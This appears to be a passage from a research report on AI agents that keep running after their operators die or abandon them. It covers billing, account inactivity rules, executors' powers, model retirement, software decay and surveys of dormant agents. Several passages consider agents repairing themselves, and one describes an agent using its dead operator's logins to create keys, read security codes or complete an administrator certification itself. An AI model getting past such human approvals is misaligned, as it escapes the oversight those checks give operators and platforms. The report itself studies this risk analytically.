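To estimate attention from the drop, the researchers assumed that a subscriber has a fixed chance each month of actively deciding whether to stay. The estimated chance averaged 18% across the ten services, ranging from about 4% to 50%. They calculated that inattention raised the sellers' revenue by an average of 87% over what the same subscribers would have paid if they had been fully attentive.

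These percentages imply long delays. If the monthly chance of an active decision is *p*, the chance of going *n* months without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Monthly chance of an active decision | Average wait | Chance of a full year without one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 months | Less than 0.1% |
| 18% | About 5½ months | 9% |
| 4.5% | About 22 months | 58% |

If agent operators resembled the average subscriber, about one in eleven of those who had lost interest would still be paying a year later without having thought about it. The share who keep paying for a long time may well be larger than in the main model. There, every subscriber to a service is equally likely to think about the payment, whereas some people check their statements monthly and others never do.

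The card data can't show whether subscribers forget to cancel or find cancelling too much trouble. Einav and colleagues also fitted a model in which everybody pays attention but cancelling is a nuisance, and it matched the data nearly as well. In that model, the nuisance raised revenue by 120%. They think inattention is probably the larger cause, but call the evidence for this circumstantial. The distinction matters for abandoned agents because an operator who knows an agent is running and keeps putting off the cancellation could still step in if it did harm.

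The numbers don't apply directly to agents for other reasons too. The study left out business cards, which probably pay for many agents, and it required at least one transaction on the account every month, which excludes most dead owners. An agent's bill also varies, unlike a streaming service's, and a sudden jump might attract attention. But a small hobby agent may cost less than a newspaper, and its charge appears on the statement under a familiar technology company's name, so it could go unnoticed.

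Einav and colleagues also estimated that asking subscribers to decide every six months whether to renew would remove 45% of the extra revenue from inattention. Under the same rule, an agent whose operator had died would lose service within six months, because nobody would answer. Prepaid credits without auto-reload already work as a yearly version of this rule.

### One account after its owner's death

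Suppose the retired teacher who set up the history society's agent dies on 10 January. The agent runs on an AWS machine and uses an OpenAI model that costs 25 cents a day. Auto-reload brings the OpenAI credits back up to $10 whenever they fall below $5. A debit card on a bank account with plenty of money pays for both services. We consider two cases: either nobody tells the bank, or the teacher's daughter reports the death on 24 January, when $8 of credits remain. AWS doesn't publish how long it waits after a missed payment before suspending an account, so the suspension date of 1 March is a guess.

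| Date | Card still live | Card cancelled on 24 January |
|---|---|---|
| January | The agent publishes its daily post as usual | The same, even after the bank cancels the card |
| Early February | AWS collects the charge for January | AWS's charge fails; the credits fall below $5, the reload fails, and OpenAI emails the teacher |
| 25 February | No change | The credits run out and the agent stops |
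| March | No change | AWS suspends the account on the 1st and closes it on the 31st |
| April | No change | The estate has until the 30th to pay the debt if it wants to reopen the account |
| June | The card expires and the bank posts a new one to the teacher's house | AWS deletes the agent's files on the 29th |
| July | If the new expiry date has reached both companies, the charges continue; if not, they begin to fail | Nothing is left to restart |
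| The following January | The agent may still be running, with no credits old enough to expire | Nothing is left to restart |

If the card is cancelled, the agent keeps running for about six and a half weeks after the teacher's death. The model stops working a few days before the machine does, and during those days the gateway keeps waking up and sending requests that OpenAI refuses. Anyone who could log in to the OpenAI account and buy $5 of credits in that time would have the agent working again.

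The auto-reload setting matters as much as the card. If the teacher had turned it off, the agent would have stopped on 25 February in both versions. In the version where the card still worked, AWS would then have kept charging the account for the machine, even though the agent on it had no model to use.

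## Account rules for users who have died or gone inactive

Even if its machine and model are paid for, an agent can lose the accounts it works through, such as an email address or a social media profile. Many companies reserve the right to delete inactive accounts, which should eventually include those of users who have died. But an agent keeps using its operator's accounts, so they may never look inactive.

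Companies rely on inactivity because they seldom hear about deaths. In *Is there a policy for passed away contributors?*, a discussion among volunteers who maintain Fedora, a version of Linux, one volunteer argues for applying the usual rule on inactive members, because without formal legal notice the project can't be sure that a contributor has died.

### What counts as activity

Google may delete a personal account and its contents after two years without use. Reading or sending an email counts as use, and so does signing in to another company's service with the Google login. The agent reads and sends email from the history society's address every morning. If that address is a personal Gmail account, this may keep the account active, but Google describes use as things "you" do while signed in and doesn't specify whether a program using a stored token counts. Google would presumably count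 activity by an agent that controls a browser logged in as the retired teacher, because it would look much like the teacher's own.

Google also treats an unused account as active if it has a current subscription bought from the company, so a storage plan keeps a dead person's account open for as long as the payment card works. A gift card balance or the past purchase of a single digital book or film is also enough, and neither requires a working card. The account may therefore outlast the agent, and whoever restarts the agent later could find that its email login still works.

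The two-year rule doesn't cover accounts that an employer or school set up. If an employee leaves an agent running on a work account, the employer has to close the account itself.

X's *Inactive account policy* advises users to log in at least every 30 days and warns that it may permanently remove accounts after "prolonged inactivity", without giving a date. X judges inactivity by logins, and the policy doesn't mention payments. Automated access probably counts as a login, since X's *How to deactivate your account* warns that some deactivated accounts keep coming back because an app with permission to use them may be "indirectly logging in".

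Meta's *Terms of Service* are vaguer, letting the company delete a personal Facebook account that is unused and "remains inactive for an extended period of time". Meta has a more precise rule for apps, the registered programs through which developers reach its services. *Maintaining Data Access* says an app may become inactive, and lose all its access tokens, if for 90 days nobody logs in to it, it makes no requests and it receives no automatic notifications. An agent that makes even one request in that period therefore keeps its app active.

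GitHub, where programmers store and share code, warns that an account with no visible activity may still be in use, and it will not release a username just because it seems abandoned. Apple's guidance for relatives on dealing with a dead person's account sets no inactivity limit.

| Account | Inactivity allowed | Does a payment count? | Does automated access count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, personal | Two years | Yes, for current subscriptions and some past purchases | Not specified, but likely if the agent uses a logged-in browser |
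| X | No fixed limit; X advises a login every 30 days | Not mentioned | Probably |
| Facebook, personal | "An extended period" | Not mentioned | Not specified |
| Meta developer app | 90 days | Not mentioned | Yes |
| GitHub | No limit in its username policy | Not mentioned | Not specified |
| Apple | No limit in its guidance on deaths | Not mentioned | Not specified |

Some organisations specify what counts as activity, which the large platforms leave open. The University of Minnesota's *GitHub Enterprise Server Community Guidelines*, which cover the university's own copy of GitHub, say an account can't become dormant if it has used an access token or a login key in the past 90 days. Programs typically log in with these. SurveyMonkey, which hosts questionnaires, may close an account after 12 months without activity, but a clause collected by ToS;DR, a site that annotates companies' terms,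 gives a payment as an example of activity. Charges to an agent's stored card could therefore keep the account open even if the agent never logged in.

A running agent could also delay Google's Inactive Account Manager, which lets a user choose up to ten people to notify, or to send data to, after a period of inactivity. PhoneArena's *What happens to your Google account when you die* gives the period as 3 to 18 months. Google's *About Inactive Account Manager* lists the signals the company checks, including recent sign-ins, use of Gmail and contact from Android phones. According to the Digital Death Directory, a University of Manitoba guide, a death certificate doesn't trigger the plan. Suppose the teacher had chosen three months and named a daughter, the person most likely to stop the agent. If Google counts the agent's use of Gmail as activity, it won't notify her until some time after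 the agent stops.

### When somebody reports the death

A report of the death removes the need to guess from activity, but what follows varies a good deal.

Reporting a death is easiest on Facebook. Under Meta's *Memorialization* policy, a Facebook friend can ask the company to turn a dead user's profile into a memorial, so a member of the history society could do it without waiting for the family. The Digital Death Directory's *Facebook* page lists an obituary among the accepted proofs. Meta says memorialisation protects against attempted logins, so it should stop an agent that logs in with a password. The policy doesn't specify what happens to tokens already issued.

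X has no memorial accounts. According to the Digital Death Directory's *X (Twitter)* page, a close relative or the estate's representative can have the account deactivated after sending identification and a death certificate. When a living user deactivates an account, an app that logs in indirectly within 30 days can reactivate it, and X tells users to withdraw the app's permission. A dead user's family can't withdraw that permission because X gives nobody access to the account. X may well block apps after a death, but its published rules don't cover this.

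| Platform | What the company may do after a report | What a successor can control |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Close the account; sometimes release its contents | Nothing; Google never gives out passwords |
| Facebook | Memorialise the profile, or delete it if the user chose that | A legacy contact can manage parts of the profile but can't log in |
| X | Deactivate the account | Nothing |
| Apple | Give access to the account's data, or delete it | Depends on the legal documents; often Apple wants a court order |
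| GitHub | Transfer public code or cancel billing | A successor can archive or transfer public code but can't log in |

Relatives, business partners and collaborators can contact GitHub about a user who has died. A successor the user named in advance can manage the user's public projects 7 days after presenting a death certificate, or 21 days after presenting an obituary. The successor can't manage private projects, where a careful operator would keep an agent's code.

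GitLab, a competitor of GitHub, lets a named successor take permanent ownership of a user's whole account, according to its *Designate an account succession beneficiary*. The successor's work then appears under the dead person's username, so an outsider could easily mistake a properly inherited account for an abandoned one.

Closing an email or social media account leaves the agent running and can make it harder to find. Google's *Submit a request regarding a deceased user's account* warns that once the company closes an account, it can't process a later request for the contents. These might include invoices from the cloud host, so an executor who suspects that an agent is still running should request the contents before asking Google to close the account.

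### What executors and liquidators may do

In the United States, the main law is the Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015), a model that each state can adopt. A fiduciary is someone with a legal duty to manage another person's affairs, such as an executor. Goldsmith (2016) reported in *Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets and Accounts* that Oregon was the first state to adopt the act, in March 2016. Most states have followed.

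The act doesn't mention AI agents, but it probably covers their files. A bill in the Rhode Island General Assembly that uses the model's definitions counts computer programs and software as "information". The Alabama Legislature's *HB14* (2016) describes a fiduciary's powers as extending to computer files, web domains and virtual currency, so those powers would also cover an agent's cryptocurrency wallet if the executor could find its key.

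Access to messages is narrower. The act follows a fixed order:

1. If the dead person gave instructions through a company's own tool, such as Inactive Account Manager, those generally prevail.
2. Without such instructions, the will or a similar document decides.
3. If neither exists, the company's terms of service apply.

An executor normally can't read a dead person's emails unless that person consented before dying, but the company may still have to provide a catalogue of them with addresses, dates and times. The catalogue could be enough to detect an abandoned agent, because replies sent after the death would show that something was still using the account.

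An executor can also ask a company to close an account, and may examine a computer that belongs to the estate. An agent running on a Mac in the teacher's study is therefore easy to stop, because the executor can turn the machine off. The act forbids a fiduciary to impersonate the dead user. It is unclear whether an executor who knowingly lets an agent keep answering email in the teacher's name would break that rule, but it would be unwise to assume they wouldn't.

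A liquidator needs a different source of authority, because the act covers the affairs of individuals and excludes an employer's digital assets that staff use for their work. Insolvency law gives the liquidator control of the company's property, including its accounts. In practice, control of the company's email may matter more than any statute. Heroku, which hosts applications, suggests that a company reinstate a dead employee's work address and use it to reset the Heroku password, and a liquidator could presumably do the same. For a personal account, Heroku asks for a court order naming the rightful heir.

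The United Kingdom has no equivalent act, so executors there depend largely on each company's procedure. The Gazette's *What happens to your social media accounts when you die?*, guidance from the UK's official journal, describes the documents X asks for, which sometimes include proof that the account belonged to the dead person. Such proof could be hard to provide for an account that an agent runs under an invented name. A chapter from Aston University, *Post mortem social media law and Facebook after death*, argues that the law should let families inherit rights in unpublished material without letting them use the account. Under that approach, the teacher's family might inherit drafts of the society's posts but couldn't log in to find out what was still publishing on the account.

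### Why heirs may not know about the agent

These procedures depend on someone knowing that the account exists. X and GitHub both ask for the username on their request forms. An agent may have its own email address and profile under a name the family has never heard, so a search for the operator's name wouldn't find either.

Warnings are unlikely to reach the family either. Google sends several notices before deleting an account, according to its *Updating our inactive account policies*, but they go to the account itself and any recovery address, both of which may belong to the dead person. If the agent handles that inbox, it may file the warning or reply to it.

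Digital Seams' *What happens to your online accounts when you die?* recommends leaving behind a password manager or a notebook of important accounts. This would help, but an heir who found an entry for a cloud host would learn only that the teacher had an account there. The heir might reasonably assume the account was for old website hosting or photo storage and leave it alone.

### Rules that name a responsible human

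Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, ties each agent to a person. According to Wikipedia's *Moltbook*, an owner claims an agent by posting on X. Meta bought the site in March 2026, and Digital Today reported that the new terms make users fully responsible for what their agents do. Reports of those terms mention neither an inactivity limit nor any provision for the user's death. The claim happens only once, so it doesn't show whether an agent still has an owner.

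The change of ownership did lead to one check on whether agents still had living owners. *Meta Acquires Moltbook* (2026) quotes a post by a user called Prakash, who said the site had cancelled every agent's key and required human verification for a new one. If so, any agent already abandoned by then should have lost access to Moltbook, though its machine and model would have kept running. The number of keys that nobody renewed would give a rough upper limit on the number of abandoned agents there. That number doesn't seem to be public, and fake accounts would greatly inflate it. OX Security's *TeamPCP Copycats* says that 99% of the 1.6 million accounts Moltbook then reported were fake. OX Security also found that users could create an agent account but not delete it, so a dead user's executor would have had little to request from the site.

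Other platforms assign responsibility similarly. AI Agent Store's *Terms of Service* hold the customer responsible for all use of paid features under the account, and the company may stop agents over unpaid charges. Facebook requires users to go by their everyday names and forbids them to transfer accounts without permission. When a user dies, a legacy contact can look after the memorial page but has no power over a program running elsewhere.

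Meta's rule for developer apps goes further by requiring an administrator to certify every year that the app still uses Meta's services and complies with its terms. An agent's daily requests keep the app active, but they don't complete the certification. If the only administrator has died, the app could lose its access to Facebook data within about a year. An agent with the administrator's login might be able to complete the certification itself, and Meta's published rules include no test that would prevent this.

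## Model retirement and software decay

An agent with a working payment card and open accounts can still lose its model. Providers usually stop serving a model a year or two after its release, to free computing capacity for new ones. The software around the model also decays, though less predictably.

### How long models last

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and a similar page from OpenAI list when each company announced and carried out its model retirements. Release dates come from endoflife.date, which tracks when software loses support, including its page *OpenAI API models*. Google Cloud's *Model versions* lists release and retirement dates for Gemini, Google's family of models.

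The table covers 39 general-purpose text models that are retired or have a fixed retirement date. It leaves out previews and specialised variants, such as those for audio or coding.

| Provider | Models | Shortest life | Median life | Longest life | Notice of retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 360 days | 485 days | 768 days | 60 to 189 days |
| OpenAI | 18 | 380 days | 617 days | 1,332 days | About six months for 14 models, three months for 4 |
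| Google | 8 | 365 days | 371 days | 481 days | 103 days for the two Gemini 2.0 models |
| All three | 39 | 360 days | 491 days | 1,332 days | |

The median model therefore lasted about 16 months. The longest-lasting models were OpenAI's from 2023, at roughly three years or more, while those it released in 2025 will have lasted between 16 and 21 months. The table exaggerates any decline in lifespan because it includes a recent model only if its provider retired it early. Still, the decline at OpenAI seems real, because every general-purpose model it released between January and November 2025 already has a retirement date, except for models that anyone can download.

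Providers retire some dated versions of a model before others. OpenAI shut down the March 2023 version of GPT-4 seven months before the last version.

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, and since December 2025 it has given 60 to 62 days. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. In October 2026, however, it gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions, and it gave no reason.

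Planned retirement dates can also slip. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini 弃用*, the Chinese version of its retirement page, gave February 2026 as the earliest retirement date for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model lasted until June.

Suppose the retired teacher who set up the history society's agent dies in January 2027. If the agent's settings name GPT-5.1, the agent will lose its model on 1 April, even if there is still money in the account. GPT-6 Luna came out in September 2026 and has no retirement date yet. If it lasts as long as OpenAI's 2025 models, OpenAI will retire it between January and June 2028.

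The same model can stay available longer from one seller than from another. Anthropic's retirement dates don't apply to Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, which sets its own. A developer asking about the *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* found that Google listed October 2026 on one of its two platforms and no date on the other.

### What happens on the retirement date

In the simplest case, an agent that calls a retired model gets an error. Anthropic rejects the request, and Google Cloud typically returns a 404 ("not found") error. The automation service Make warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. Rinkesh's *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working* describes the same kind of failure for a paying Google customer.

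Fallback models can keep an agent running after its main model is retired, but they help less if they all come from one provider, because providers retire models in batches. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5, its mini, nano and pro versions, o3 and o3-pro on 11 December 2026. An operator who chose several of OpenAI's best models in autumn 2025 could lose them all at once. A fallback from another company is safer, as long as its API key and payment method still work.

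An agent avoids the error if its settings name an alias, a general label that the provider can point to a newer model. Google's "gemini-flash-latest" pointed to Gemini 3 Flash Preview from January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash from May, according to Google's list of updates. OpenAI's "chat-latest" works similarly. In its *Changelog*, OpenAI lists a new model for this alias on 24 November 2026 and promises regular updates.

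But an ordinary model name is easy to mistake for an alias of this kind. In *Clarification needed*, a developer asks whether "gpt-5-mini" will continue to work after OpenAI shuts down the dated version, "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07". It won't, since OpenAI lists both names for shutdown. A name containing "latest" can also stop working. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 2026 shutdowns for "chatgpt-4o-latest", "codex-mini-latest" and "gpt-5-chat-latest".

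Google has also begun redirecting requests for an exact model version to a different model. On 8 October 2026 it started sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, only eight weeks after 3.7 came out. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1 December, after 29 days' notice.

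An agent may still break after redirection. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Pro brings several incompatible changes, including stricter checks on function calling, the format of a model's requests for a program to use a tool. The stricter checks might not affect a program that only requests text, but an agent uses tools for nearly everything.

The new model may also cost more. Google charges redirected customers the replacement's price, and prices can rise even when the model stays the same. The price of Gemini 4 Carbon doubled when an introductory offer ended on 30 November 2026. An agent that had been spending 25 cents a day on it would then use up $50 of prepaid credits in 100 days instead of 200.

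### The same instructions, read by a different model

Switching an agent to another model to keep it running can change its behaviour. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* explains that dated model versions exist so that customers can keep performance and behaviour consistent. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change*, which is about ChatGPT, acknowledges that even subtle changes in a model's responses may affect people's workflows.

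Aliases already replace old models without anyone's involvement, which gives some support to Hu and Fangting's argument that ownerless agents drift from their original purpose. This kind of drift doesn't require agents to compete in a market.

It is unclear how far an agent's behaviour would drift under a newer model. Shapira and colleagues spent several days rewording a single instruction about email. A newer model might have understood the first version, or it might misread the final one. An attentive operator would test the new model on a few messages before relying on it, but no one would test an abandoned agent's new model before it dealt with real correspondents.

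### Changed interfaces

A model provider can also withdraw the interface through which programs reach a model, or a service built on top of it. The withdrawals that OpenAI scheduled for the second half of 2026 include:

- The Assistants API, an older interface for building assistants, on 26 August after a year's notice.
- Agent Builder, a tool for designing agents, on 30 November after about six months' notice.
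- Reusable prompts, which let customers store instructions with OpenAI, also on 30 November.

The last of these could leave an agent with a working model but without its instructions, unless someone had copied them into the agent's own code.

Google has given much less warning for some of its newer products. It announced a new format for its Interactions API on 6 May 2026 and planned to remove the old one on 8 June. In September it replaced a preview of its Antigravity agent, which can write code and manage files, and allowed 18 days before shutting down the old version. Anyone running the agent's tools on their own machines had to update their programs to handle new tool names and a new way of editing files.

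Small changes can cause an agent to fail. Starting with the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, Anthropic rejects any request that sets "temperature", a number that controls how varied a model's answers are. An agent using an earlier version can still set it for older models, but gets an error if it sends an unusual value to a newer one. A fallback model can therefore fail on its first use because of a setting that worked with the original.

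The platforms an agent posts on change their interfaces too, as Twitter did in 2023.

### Tokens, certificates and full disks

Since OpenClaw renews only some login tokens, an agent's lifetime can depend on which kind the operator chose. A provider may also retire a whole type of key. Google at one point warned in its documentation that the Gemini interface would reject standard keys from September 2026. *Gemini docs*, which tracks changes to that documentation, records that Google removed the warning late that month. If Google had gone ahead, every abandoned agent with such a key would have lost access to Gemini at about the same time.

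Fewer agents need a web certificate, a file that lets a visitor's browser confirm that it has reached the real site. An agent that runs its own website needs a valid one, but if an agent only contacts other companies' services, those companies maintain the certificates.

The CA/Browser Forum (2025), in which browser makers and certificate issuers set common rules, voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47. The timetable, as given by Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, is as follows:

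| Certificate issued from | Maximum life |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

A site whose operator renews certificates by hand will therefore fail sooner after the operator disappears. But few people will want to renew by hand every six or seven weeks, so the rule will probably lead more operators to use programs that renew automatically, and those programs keep running after the operator disappears. Overall, the rule could shorten or lengthen the time that abandoned agents keep running. The same vote cuts from 398 days to 10 the time an issuer can reuse an earlier check of who controls a web domain, so even automatic renewal will fail soon after the domain registration lapses.

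How fast a disk fills depends on how much the agent writes to it. On a machine with 20 gigabytes free, an agent that adds 10 megabytes of logs and notes a day would take about five and a half years to fill the disk. A forgotten background script that writes one megabyte a minute would fill it in two weeks. The second case is plausible, since Shapira and colleagues' agents left scripts running indefinitely.

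### What happens when people re-run old software

The clearest measurements of software decay come from attempts to re-run scientists' notebooks, which combine code with its results. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2023) describes an automated attempt to re-run about 15,800 of them. Of these, 1,203 (7.6%) ran without an error, and 879 (5.6%) gave the same results as the originals.

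Decay explains only some of those failures, so the figures are less bad for an unmaintained agent than they look. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) examined 19 notebooks more closely. Two were fully reproducible, 15 were not, and two were uncertain. Eleven of the 15 failed because data files were missing, often because the scientists had never supplied them. The other four failed because of libraries, the ready-made code that a program borrows from elsewhere. One of those four needed a library version that could no longer be downloaded.

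Both studies also moved the software to a new machine. An abandoned agent normally stays on the same machine, with the libraries it had when it last worked, and those don't stop working just because newer versions exist. The notebook results therefore apply more to a dormant agent that somebody tries to restart elsewhere, or one whose host replaces the machine, than to an agent that is still running.

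An agent whose libraries are never updated keeps any security holes that later versions fix. Automatic updates close some of those holes, but they can also break the agent. If the operator switches updates off before disappearing, the agent will probably run longer but be less secure.

### Whether an agent could repair itself

Current models write code well, so an agent might fix many of these faults without help. It could install a missing library, delete old logs or rewrite a request in a new format. OpenAI already encourages customers to use its coding agent, Codex, to move a project from a retiring model to the recommended replacement. OpenAI also publishes machine-readable shutdown dates, so an agent could check every week whether its model was about to be retired.

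Automated repair of old software has had mixed results. *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds the software environment a set of notebooks needs. The system got notebooks from two projects, gpax and mofax, running after earlier attempts had failed during installation. For a third, PhysiCOOL, installation succeeded, but a module was still missing when the code ran. A fourth, braincharts, still stopped after the rebuild because it couldn't find a file.

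This evidence is only indirectly relevant, because people started each repair and decided what counted as success. An abandoned agent would have to notice the fault, decide that fixing it was part of its job, and have permission to change its own settings. Trials of continuously running agents have been too short to test this. Even Masumori and colleagues' trial lasted about twelve weeks, while the median model lasts 16 months.

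An agent uses its model to work out repairs, so it can't repair the loss of its only model. After the retirement date, the gateway still runs and sends requests. Changing one line in a settings file would solve the problem, but the agent has no working model with which to figure that out. It must make the change before the retirement date or have a fallback model that still works.

The agent might well get the warning, since Anthropic and OpenAI email customers when a model they use is about to retire. If the teacher registered the OpenAI account with the history society's address, the email would arrive in the inbox the agent reads every morning. A capable agent with access to its own settings could then switch models in a few minutes. It could equally well file the email as routine, or write to ask the teacher what to do, as Shapira and colleagues' agents tended to.

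Other failures lie outside the agent's own machine, where better code doesn't help:

| Failure | Could the agent fix it by changing code or settings? | What else it might need |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incompatible library | Often | A version that is still available |
| Changed request format | Often | A model that still works while it makes the repair |
| Announced model retirement | Yes, if it acts in time | Permission to change its settings |
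| Full disk | Usually, by deleting files | Enough care not to delete its own notes |
| Revoked key | No | Someone who can log in and create another |
| Code sent to the operator's phone | No | The phone, or a person who has it |
| Declined card | No | Another source of money |
| Service withdrawn without a replacement | Only by finding a substitute | An account with another company |

OpenAI recommended no replacement when it shut down its Sora 2 video models and the interface for using them in September 2026. An agent that made videos with Sora would have needed another company's service, which normally requires a new account and a payment method.

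An agent logged in to its operator's accounts might get around some of these obstacles, perhaps by creating a new key through the provider's website or reading a security code sent by email. A code sent to a dead person's phone is much harder to get, and a check that requires the operator's face or identity document is harder still to pass. Self-repair should therefore keep agents running longer when the problem is their software, but help much less when they lose an outside approval.

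### Agents with their own copy of a model

An agent can avoid model retirement if it runs an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI released two, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Once a copy is on the agent's disk, OpenAI can't withdraw it, redirect requests to another model or raise its price. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, but others can't download them. It hopes to make retired models available again someday, which could let an agent that stopped when its model was retired start again.

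A local model also removes one cause of drift, because the agent's instructions go to the same model in 2030 as in 2026. The agent's accumulating notes could still change what it does.

The other causes of failure remain. The agent still needs logins for email and social media, and those services can change their interfaces or revoke its tokens. Its disk can fill up. It also needs a more powerful machine, since the model now runs there rather than on a provider's computers. If the machine is rented, it costs more, so the agent stops sooner if the money is limited. On a computer in the teacher's study, the agent stops when the hardware fails or the family disconnects the electricity.

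## Activity surveys of idle servers and unused agents

An agent that loses its model can leave behind a running machine and valid credentials. Several surveys have counted leftovers of this kind. Energy researchers measured how many company servers were idle, and security firms have recently counted their customers' unused agents. The results give some idea of how badly organisations keep track of what they own, but they are a poor guide to how many abandoned agents are still working, because the surveys cover inactive servers and agents.

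### How to tell that a server is doing nothing

A comatose server is a powered machine that has shown no sign of useful activity for six months or more. The most detailed measurements come from *New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are 'Comatose'* (2015), by Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher at Stanford University, and Jon Taylor of the consultancy Anthesis. They examined records of nearly 4,000 servers in North America. The records came from customers of TSO Logic, which sells software for finding waste in data centres.

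A server with low processor use may still do a small but important job, so Koomey and Taylor recommend also checking whether people or other programs are connecting to it. They left out servers that were waiting to enter service, so the servers they counted as comatose were either abandoned or more than the company would ever need.

Koomey and Taylor (2017), in *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux*, describe the procedure in more detail:

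1. Every five minutes, the software records signs of activity, including network traffic, users, connections, and memory and processor use.
2. It groups the readings into 15-minute intervals and marks each interval active or inactive.
3. A server that is active in at least 5% of the intervals counts as active.
4. A server with some activity, but in fewer than 5% of the intervals, counts as idle.
5. A server with no activity at all for six months counts as comatose.

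Koomey and Taylor give 5,760 15-minute intervals for the six months, but that many intervals add up to only 60 days. Six months would contain about 17,500. If the software covered only 60 days, some of the "comatose" servers may have been machines that ran a job once a quarter.

Suppose the retired teacher's agent had run on one of these servers. If it woke once a day for a few minutes, it would be active in one or two of the day's 96 intervals, and the server would count as idle. If it checked every 30 minutes, which is OpenClaw's default, it would be active in about half the intervals, and the server would count as active. The server would not count as comatose in either case, even if the teacher had died.

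### A quarter to a third of the machines

The first study estimated that 30% of servers were comatose. The second study added seven facilities, but one of the original five withdrew. Koomey reports in *Our newest work on comatose/zombie servers, out this week* that this brought the sample to more than 16,000 physical servers and 32,000 virtual machines. A virtual machine is a portion of a physical computer that behaves like a separate computer, and it is what most cloud customers rent.

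| Machines | Data from | Comatose |
|---|---|---|
| Physical servers, original five facilities | 2014 | 30% |
| The same, without the facility that withdrew | 2014 | 34% |
| The same four facilities a year later | 2015 | 8% |
| Physical servers, seven new facilities | 2015 | 23% |
| Original five and seven new facilities combined | 2014 and 2015 | 25% |
| Virtual machines, all eleven remaining facilities | 2015 | 30% |

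The 25% estimate is for companies that have done nothing about the problem. Koomey and Taylor calculated it using the original group's figures from before its managers cleaned up. With the later figures, the combined share was about 20%.

The result for virtual machines is the most relevant to agents, because Shapira and colleagues' agents, like the teacher's, ran on rented virtual machines. It is also somewhat surprising that companies forgot them about as often as physical servers, since companies had adopted virtual machines partly to make better use of their hardware.

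A dozen facilities is a small sample, and the first group's figure for 2014 rose by four percentage points when one facility dropped out. The companies also weren't randomly selected, since they had all chosen to use TSO Logic's software, perhaps because they already suspected waste. Koomey and Taylor did the second study in their own time without outside funding, but their data came from a company that profits when customers worry about idle servers. The two researchers advise caution about precise conclusions until larger samples exist.

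Koomey and Taylor were less cautious in 2015, when they applied the 30% to an estimated 35 million servers worldwide and arrived at 10 million comatose ones. A sample of four thousand servers in North America can't support a worldwide figure. They point out that McKinsey and the Uptime Institute, which advises data centres, had reached similar estimates. But both had put the share at "up to 30%", so the average could be much lower.

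The data are more than ten years old and predate the kind of AI agents discussed here. They suggest that ordinary companies commonly forgot about machines, though the true share of forgotten machines is uncertain.

### What happened when managers saw the figures

The fall from 34% to 8% is probably the most useful result. Once managers at the four remaining facilities saw how many comatose servers they had, they removed most of them within a year. Some facilities also added servers during that time, which alone would have lowered the percentage a little.

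There was no comparison group of companies that didn't see the data, so some of the decline might have happened anyway, though a drop that large in one year would be a strange coincidence. Participants in the Uptime Institute's 2012 Server Roundup likewise identified about 20,000 comatose servers and shut them off.

This suggests that forgotten machines often stay on because nobody has looked for them, and that few people want to keep them once they know about them. The same may well be true of abandoned agents inside companies. A list of agents with their costs and last known owners could lead to many shutdowns if someone has the authority to act on it. The teacher's agent has no such manager, and the nearest equivalent is an executor reading a bank statement.

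### Idle machines in the cloud

Many companies in Koomey and Taylor's studies ran their own data centres, where a forgotten server doesn't produce a separate bill. A rented cloud machine does, so its owner might notice it sooner. Recent figures show that cloud customers still waste plenty despite monthly bills, but none of these figures separate forgotten machines from other kinds of waste.

Flexera (2026), which sells software for managing technology spending, surveys cloud customers every year and estimates that they waste 29% of what they spend on basic cloud services. This share rose for the first time in five years, even though 63% of the organisations have a team dedicated to controlling cloud costs. TechInformed's *AI workloads drive estimated cloud waste to 29%* explains that the figure comes from 753 cloud managers and users, who each estimated their own organisation's waste. It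 covers any spending they considered avoidable, so it would include the excess cost of busy machines that are larger than necessary. It may also miss forgotten machines, the most relevant ones here, because people can't easily estimate what those cost.

Direct measurements avoid that problem. *Coach* (2025) uses two weeks of records from May 2024 for more than a million virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud. It finds low use everywhere, even though it takes each machine's highest use in every five-minute interval, which if anything understates the wasted capacity. However, two weeks is too short to show that anyone has abandoned a machine, and the study was designed to find spare capacity that Microsoft could sell to other customers.

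*The Case for Time-Shared Computing Resources* (2025) reports a similar pattern at OVHcloud, a European host. Its data include virtual private servers, which a hobbyist might rent cheaply to run an agent. Much of the capacity went unused all week. The study measures use by processor activity, which Koomey and Taylor had warned is not enough to identify a comatose machine.

That warning applies even more strongly to agents. An agent that uses a commercial model leaves the heavy computing to the model provider, so its own machine is idle most of the day. A hosting provider that used low processor activity to identify abandoned agents would therefore flag many whose operators still read their messages every day.

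### Agents that have not run for months

Surveys of agents themselves began to appear in 2026. In October, Arrakis Security, an Israeli start-up, announced that most of the agents it had examined were dormant but could still reach company systems (Hackread, *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant*, 2026).

*Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a 12-week audit in which Arrakis checked when thousands of agents in its customers' working systems had last run. Of the agents that were still enabled, 76% had not run in 60 days and 44% had not run in 180 days. Arrakis could measure gaps longer than the audit because it used stored dates.

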